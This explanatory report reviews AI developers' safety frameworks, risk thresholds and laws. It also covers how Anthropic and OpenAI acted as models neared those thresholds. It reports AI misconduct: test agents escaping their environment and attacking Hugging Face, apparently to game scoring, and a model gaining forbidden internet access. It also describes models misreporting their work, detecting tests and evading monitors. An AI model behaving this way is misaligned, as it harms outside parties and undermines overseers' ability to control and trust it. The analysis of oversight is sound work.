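But a system card also describes how a model behaves, and a weaker model can behave worse. Within two weeks of GPT-4.1's release, the researcher Owain Evans reported that, after extra training on insecure computer code, it gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o did after similar training. Although this doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was dangerous in ordinary use, it shows why being less capable than o3 was a poor reason to publish less about the model's behaviour.

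Boeing's description of MCAS as part of an existing system similarly reduced paperwork, although the consequences were far worse. OpenAI had more freedom than Boeing because no regulator had to agree that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. It later published some of the model's test results on a web page, so outsiders eventually got part of what a system card would have contained.

### Who can move a threshold

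The wording of a framework often leaves the company room to decide later. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so a model might not count if a competitor's could do the same. xAI lists measurements it "may" use. Anthropic "expects" to meet several of its own recommendations but says it can't guarantee this. Hedges about what the company will do weaken a framework, but some of these hedges are honest, because nobody can promise that a safeguard will withstand every attack.

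At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the analysis behind each threshold. Since April 2025, OpenAI has also said that it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

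Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much risk classification depends on how a threshold is defined. The company rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised this threshold in April and again in July. One way to meet the threshold is for the rate of progress to double. Anthropic illustrates this with a model's "effective" scale, which combines computing power and better methods. If that scale normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of growth into one, making the scale grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

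Since July, Anthropic has compared progress both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest progress it sustained over a long period before such help. Suppose growth had slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, and AI research tools brought it back to ninefold. Without the tools, ninefold growth would take two years, so they have doubled the rate of progress. But the rate is no higher than it was before the slowdown, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic uses this test because it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and in this example AI may only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere. This makes sense, though it means that AI could account for much of a company's progress without the threshold being met.

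In February 2026, Anthropic said in its public record of policy updates that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had met an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it liked. It gave this as its reason for publishing extra reports (Anthropic, 2026). This could raise the suspicion that Anthropic revised the threshold because its models were getting close to it. However, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic decided in November that it had met the revised threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

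Developers have good reasons to want adjustable thresholds, since a company that never revised its first ones would end up guarding against some of the wrong things. In 2023 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would trigger stronger safeguards. A year later it concluded that the level it had chosen didn't justify them. It also found that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve the tests. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that people are still learning how to assess these risks.

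Revisions to a risk threshold can make a growing danger look normal, as they did with the space shuttle's O-rings. A revision is easier to trust if the company explains what it learned about the danger, says how close its current models are to the old and new thresholds, and gets the change approved by someone who doesn't gain from a release. Anthropic's public list of changes meets the first condition fairly well.

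In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release, and that it had started to use safety cases. UA.News reported in *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* that Anthropic was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models.

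At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which the industry could adjust as safety methods improved. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. A perplexity limit is much more precise than a threshold worded as "significantly help", but it measures general ability rather than danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

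### Legal categories

Lawmakers have borrowed from these frameworks but needed a way to decide which companies their rules apply to. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of the model's weights multiplied by the number of *tokens* (words or parts of words) in its training text. For a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

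6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

This model falls just below the threshold, but training it on 20 trillion tokens would put it above, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Nobody thinks the extra text would make a safe model dangerous. The advantage of counting operations is that a company can do it before training starts and has little room to dispute the result. The main drawback is that developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing, for example by training a small model on the answers of a large one.

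The Act allows for mistakes in both directions. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold. This resembles the two-stage review that seemed best for pathogen research.

Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, published in July 2025. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its own framework. Signatories must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, so a company whose model has reached every existing tier must add another.

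California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers, such as weapons or a model escaping control. People who discuss catastrophic risk may mean very different events. The American military's Catastrophic category starts at a single death, while Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for threats to human existence or the stability of the world.

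Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. The framework must describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so the state requires thresholds but lets each company set its own. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, but gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious safety incident.

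Requiring companies to follow what they publish gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a legal compliance document separate from their voluntary framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that Anthropic's compliance document is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding rules on models used only inside the company. Even a weak document that a court can enforce may be worth more than a strong one that the company can rewrite, but readers need to know which document contains each promise.

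### The charge of unreasonable confidence

In 2025 Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, reviewed five companies' safety frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They argue that a company should estimate the total risk it imposes on society and stop if that risk exceeds the benefits. The frameworks instead list foreseeable dangers and guard against each one, which suggests that any danger not listed is small enough to ignore.

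They illustrate this by adding words that the companies left out. For example, Google DeepMind described its safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", and the writers insert "we assess to" before "pose". A company can apply safeguards only to the dangers it detects, and testers might miss a dangerous ability because they used poor methods or because the model deliberately hid it. The writers found no framework that gave a probability of missing a danger or stated how much risk was acceptable.

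Later revisions have addressed part of this criticism. Anthropic now publishes regular reports in which it must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the possibility that models have "stronger covert capabilities than we believe", which is almost exactly the qualification the critics wanted. They objected in 2025 that Anthropic treated an AI undermining its operators as a future problem, and Anthropic now has a threshold for misaligned AI. They also judged OpenAI by its 2023 framework, before it added the research categories on hidden abilities and evading safeguards.

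They criticised Anthropic for deleting a promise to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause. This complaint has become more serious because Anthropic has since made the pause itself conditional on what competitors do.

The demand for numbers is mostly unmet. In the headings of its August report, Anthropic grades its main claims with words such as "low" and "very unlikely", which readers interpret in very different ways. The formula for the chance that an argument is wrong also applies here. A company might put the risk from known dangers at one in 10,000. If there is a 10 percent chance that its list omits something important, and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in that case, the possible omission adds a risk of one in 1,000, which is ten times the risk from everything on the list.

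The argument for using older industries as models is less convincing. It cites as good examples NASA's published numerical estimates of failure and the oil industry's practice of turning unknown risks into documented ones. But NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000, which was far too low, and BP's documented plan for the Gulf of Mexico included walruses, which do not live there. Publishing a number is still worthwhile because outsiders can test it, as Feynman did with NASA's.

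The writers also believe that building artificial superintelligence at the current level of understanding would most likely lead to disaster. Many AI researchers disagree, but the criticism of the frameworks doesn't depend on this belief. Someone who thought the chance of disaster was 1 percent would have just as much reason to ask how the companies account for dangers they haven't thought of.

### Grading the frameworks

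In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published scores for all twelve frameworks. Their 65 criteria, based on risk management in other dangerous industries, covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent, with Anthropic's framework first and OpenAI's close behind at 33 percent. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored 52 percent. The largest gaps included numerical limits on acceptable risk and a systematic search for unknown dangers, which the MIRI writers had also found missing.

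The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, graded eight companies in the same month on safety more broadly, including current harms, governance and what each company tells the public. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and no company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans.

Both sets of graders favour stricter safety measures and chose their own criteria, so the rankings are probably more informative than the exact scores. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which could raise its marks for reporting risk and lower them for commitment.

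A high score for the text of a framework also doesn't mean that the company follows it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. The delay hardly matters, but a weak test can lead a company to misjudge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and nobody could have found the weak tests by grading the policy.

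## What AI companies did as models approached their thresholds

A good framework is of little use if the company ignores it when a model approaches a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI had models approach thresholds several times between May 2025 and November 2026. Most of the evidence about what the companies decided is their own, and outsiders have checked only parts of it.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In one test behind that decision, small groups had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet averaged 25 percent of the marks, and people who also had the model averaged 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated from modelling that an improvement of up to 2.8 times was acceptable and that five times would add a significant risk of catastrophe. The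 result was below 2.8, but each average had a margin of error of 13 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the true improvement could have been as small as 1.3 times or as large as six.

Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold, though it hadn't established that it was. It turned on classifiers that block requests about the most dangerous weapons, tightened security around the model's weights, and released the model commercially.

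About a week before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders who already had access to systems that handle the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic for weakening a requirement just before having to meet it. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, since stopping a skilled employee with legitimate access is very hard. But the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because it had learned something about security or because it was running out of time to meet the original one.

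### OpenAI's first "High" ratings

OpenAI made a similar choice that July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs for its user. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in that category. It released the product with monitors that checked conversations about biology. In February 2026 it did the same for cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and reserved some advanced uses for security professionals it had vetted.

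In all three cases the company acted because it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold. This is a much better burden of proof than the one the *Columbia* engineers faced. Acting was also fairly cheap, because filters inconvenience some biologists and security researchers but still let the company sell the model. These decisions are therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if caution meant not selling it.

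The GPT-5.3-Codex rating also led to a dispute about what "High" required. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its operators, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it didn't think this one could do. That rule is reasonable, but readers could not have known about it, and OpenAI had an interest in the narrower reading because the broader one would have required it to do more work.

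### Anthropic drops its pause promise

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. TIME reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would delay a model only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while others carried on. The company also said its tests often couldn't determine whether a model was over a threshold. And a single company probably couldn't achieve some of the protection needed at higher levels, such as security against the best-funded governments. Anthropic could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

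Chris Painter of METR worried about what would replace Anthropic's promise, because without a fixed point at which the company has to stop, danger can grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, so competition was arguably not a new reason for the change. But the change was smaller than the headlines suggested, because since October 2024 the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

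A promise doesn't protect anyone if the company would break it under pressure, and it may lead a regulator to think the problem is solved. But Anthropic's old promise gave its managers a strong reason to finish the safeguards on time, and that reason is now weaker.

In November 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it had delayed part of its training of new models to strengthen safety, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). InfoCom puts the delay at six weeks and reports that Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

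### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents that were taking a test of hacking ability escaped the test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

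The incident is better documented than anything else in this history, because the victim, Hugging Face, reported it first and METR investigated independently. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored.

OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model at the time. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. As with Boeing's rating of MCAS, a low first estimate led to less scrutiny.

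Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had also broken into outside systems during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in early August (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). California sued OpenAI in November. In the lawsuit, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). It isn't clear how serious the other 79 alleged incidents were.

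### Did the categories cover harm during testing?

AI companies mostly did not act as their models approached the thresholds. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to have safeguards in place during development only for a Critical model, and none of its models had that rating in July. The company's advisers reviewed reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, then advised whether the model was, in the words of OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "safe enough to deploy". The framework also covered powerful agents that OpenAI used only internally, but a model still being tested had no rating yet because the tests were meant to determine it.

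Legal definitions came a little closer to covering the Hugging Face attack. California's definition includes a model that escapes its developer's control, and in May OpenAI (2026) had published a document explaining how its practices fitted the Californian and European rules. But the attack apparently fell far short of the deaths or damage that California counts as catastrophic. A definition based on the size of the harm is badly suited to early warnings like this one.

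Testing a model can be more dangerous than ordinary use, because testers trying to find the worst it can do give it tools, plenty of time and a hard problem, and often remove the restrictions that customers would face. The *Thresher* also sank during a test. Submarine designers know that the first deep dive is risky, but the AI frameworks treated a test mainly as a way to measure danger.

Safeguards designed around malicious users also hindered the victim, Hugging Face. An engineer at the security company Illumio, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, said that restrictions on leading models had prevented Hugging Face's staff from using them while responding to the attack. OpenAI has since created separate access levels for defenders.

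### Astra reaches "Critical"

On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a different model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* makes clear that the assessment was preliminary, though some news reports treated it as a final rating.

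OpenAI paused any activity involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* calls it one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back development for security reasons. Other work on Astra continued, and Sam Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI wanted to make the model generally available and hoped the delay wouldn't be long.

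Eleven days later, the company had also paused two weeks of training that prepares models for release, and its largest planned training run was on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said teams would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their runs to meet the new requirements (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). The company restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

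The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing a training run needs, so a run that would have taken 100 days takes about 120 on the same machines. OpenAI made it compulsory for training its more capable models and for any use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a small group of testers could use its full hacking ability. The company had gone from its first High rating for cyberattacks to its first Critical one in about seven months.

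The rating therefore led to action, as intended. OpenAI paused work, spent money on monitoring and restricted access. The public still got a restricted version within days, although a reader of the framework might have expected the highest category to delay public release for some time. The decision could still be sensible if the restrictions hold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit Apollo Research, but OpenAI itself decided the rating and judged that the safeguards were sufficient.

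### Who assesses the risk at OpenAI

On 17 August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the group responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied the report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report, then added the denial and admitted that her outlet should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

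The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because both say that senior staff in areas such as biology and cyberattacks are responsible for the risks in their own area. According to OpenAI, these staff all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, and still form a preparedness team. Specialists may well do better work inside the teams that know each subject. But for extreme hazards, it matters whether somebody still looks for dangers that fall between the specialists' areas, as the problems between components did in the early missile programmes. It is unclear from either account whether anybody does.

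### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access despite new measures meant to prevent this. OpenAI reported in November that it had stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

At the end of the month OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model hadn't met OpenAI's safety standards. In OpenAI's own milder description, reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" or with how it told users what work it had done.

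Neither problem falls under the three dangers that OpenAI's framework tracks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the highest possible cyber rating, but held back the next version because of behaviour for which the framework had no level. The staff who made that decision clearly looked beyond the official categories, which speaks well of them. But it also means that outsiders had no published standard for judging that decision or the later one to release a successor.

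That successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI rated it Critical for cyberattacks, and it was the company's first public release with a High rating for AI self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes system card results comparing the new model with GPT-6 Astra. The new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

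OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, as thezvi says. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because the model reported its own work poorly, and on this measure GPT-6.2 was worse than GPT-6, the last model the public had. The quoted comparisons are with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1.

### A review at each stage

The day after releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI described how it now handles a model from training onwards. While a model is in training, the company assumes it might misbehave and relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its leading models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out, so that engineers can find weak points first. Once employees start using the model for real work, it needs wider access, and OpenAI depends more on the model's own good behaviour. A model must pass a safety review before moving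 to each new stage.

This corrects the main gap in the earlier framework, because the first stage is now one in which harm can happen. The company can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In August, it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour starting. If that target still applies, nearly all the delay comes before the order, and a fast agent can do a lot in that time.

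The description is less definite about who decides. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions. Under the 2025 framework, the company's leaders could reject the group's advice, although a board committee oversaw them.

Some employees doubt that these measures will be enough for the next models. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Exame reports that they said unreleased models had become more capable and harder to control. Some of these models may never be released to the public. Neither company had announced a general halt by the end of November.

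### What an AI safety case would have to show

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing this kind of training on a leading model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability can bring surprises that an aircraft engineer wouldn't face.

Suppose a company wants to argue that a new model won't secretly work against it. Apollo Research will examine four claims of this kind at OpenAI, and together they make a good outline of a safety case:

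- Training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- The model hasn't attempted it while employees were using it.
- If the model did reason about subversion, monitors would detect it.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and each can fail. A company might run 1,000 tests and see no subversion. By the rule of thumb used for the missiles, this result rules out only subversion rates above about 0.3 percent. At a rate just below that, a model given a million tasks would attempt subversion nearly 3,000 times. The argument relies on the fourth claim, that monitors would catch these attempts, so evidence that a model can evade monitors weakens the whole argument.

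Tests may also not represent real use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a company could use the scores to rank models, but the scores are less useful for estimating how often a model will misbehave.

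Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that most work on AI safety cases leaves out much of the method used in older industries. Engineers in those industries start a safety case when they start the design, and revise it until they retire the system. Under most proposals for AI, developers would start the case once the model is finished, to judge whether it is safe to release. The paper points out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, as well as because it passed its tests. Similarly, it says, an AI developer should explain what it left out of the training data, why it chose its training method over others, and what it will do if a problem appears after release.

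Feakins and colleagues also object that one published template uses test results alone to support the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without arguing why those results justify the claim. Another paper suggests that arguments about a company's safety culture matter only for less capable systems, which they think is backwards. They also ask when a fault becomes a hazard, since it seems strange to say that giving a model slightly the wrong goal is a hazard only once it could cost billions of dollars. They warn that without the wider process, a safety case may become "paper safety", a document that confirms what the company had already decided, like the Nimrod's safety case.

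Their criticism fits the Hugging Face attack well, since a safety case that began at release would have begun too late. But they support their alternative with the record of safety cases in other industries, where there is very little evidence that the documents themselves made anything safer. Their comparison with aircraft also depends on developers knowing how their choices affect the result. An engineer can calculate how a thicker wing spar changes the load the wing can bear, but nobody can yet calculate how a change in training data will alter what a model does under pressure. A careful history of the design is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an aircraft, and developers will have to depend on testing and monitoring more than Feakins and colleagues would like.

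It is also hard to decide when to stop adding safety measures. Feakins and colleagues note that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems infinitely severe. They suggest that the British ALARP test can soften this problem, but they don't work out how. If the harm is infinite, no safety measure costs too much, so the test gives no stopping point. To set one, a company would have to state how large a chance of catastrophe it would accept, and nearly all the frameworks omit that number.

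### Are AI companies getting used to danger?

In September 2026 Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argued that AI companies are prone to the same gradual drift that Vaughan found at NASA. They name four causes and give an example of each:

- *Production pressure*. Companies and governments are racing each other, so the person who wants to delay a release has to prove that it is dangerous.
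- *False assurance from prior success*. A model passes its tests and causes no disaster, and people take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are good.
- *Structural secrecy*. Safety researchers, product teams and executives work separately, so a warning may not reach the person who decides.
- *Weak independent oversight*. Companies write the thresholds, run the tests and judge the results, much as Boeing's staff did for the FAA.

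If they are right, a company could complete every step of its framework and still drift towards a disaster.

The evidence for normalization at AI companies is so far mostly an analogy with past accidents. Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can't show how often such pressures end in disaster. They acknowledge this, and say that framework revisions and safety researchers' departures are equally consistent with normalization and with companies learning as they go. AI companies also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

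They do propose a way to tell the two apart. If companies are learning, their rules should change when they find out something new about safety. If danger is becoming normal, the rules should loosen in response to competitors. Here is how five of the main decisions look on that test:

| Decision | Main reason the company gave | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI says it may relax requirements if a rival releases a risky model (April 2025) | Competition | Looser |
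| Anthropic adds level 3 safeguards (May 2025) | Test results | Stricter |
| Anthropic drops its pause promise (February 2026) | Competition | Looser |
| OpenAI pauses training and adds monitoring (August 2026) | Hugging Face and Astra's test results | Stricter |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Test results | Stricter |

The companies seem to have become stricter about particular models when they had bad news about them, and to have loosened their general promises when they were thinking about rivals. Five decisions are far too few to prove this, and companies choose which reasons to announce. A proper study would have independent readers classify every revision without knowing what had happened that month.

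The pauses are the best evidence against the theory. NASA studied the burnt O-rings it found and kept flying, whereas OpenAI stopped work for days or weeks, delayed its largest training run and paid for much more monitoring. OpenAI told reporters that the pause had hurt it competitively, and Pachocki has since argued for limiting how far the most powerful systems may advance until they can be reliably controlled.

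But most of this happened after an attack on another company had become public. NASA also stopped flying for more than two and a half years after it lost *Challenger*. Normalization is about warnings that come before an accident, when only insiders know about them and it would be easy to carry on. GPT-6.1 is the closest example here, because OpenAI held it back even though it hadn't hurt any outsiders. But OpenAI was under the most intense public scrutiny it had ever faced, so we don't know whether it would have done the same under less scrutiny.

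The GPT-6.2 results are a better place to look for drift, because they compare the model with the one before it. OpenAI could use a fixed baseline for honesty and monitoring, as it does for biological weapons, by setting a limit on evasion now and keeping it for later models.

Barkett and colleagues recommend that a model advance to the next stage only with positive evidence that it is safe, and that the people who can stop it be independent of those who want to release it. OpenAI's stage reviews partly meet the first recommendation but not the second, because the reviewers work for the company and its leaders make the final decision.

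### What outsiders can check

Outside assessors could help with this. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train.

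Several researchers were disappointed with the terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that nobody could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expected access to deepen.

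The restriction on conversations matters because documents contain only what people chose to write down. At NASA, the managers' real reason for trusting the second O-ring wasn't in the waiver, and investigators learned it by asking the managers.

The rules on publication are more generous. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's summary of them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it hears from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.
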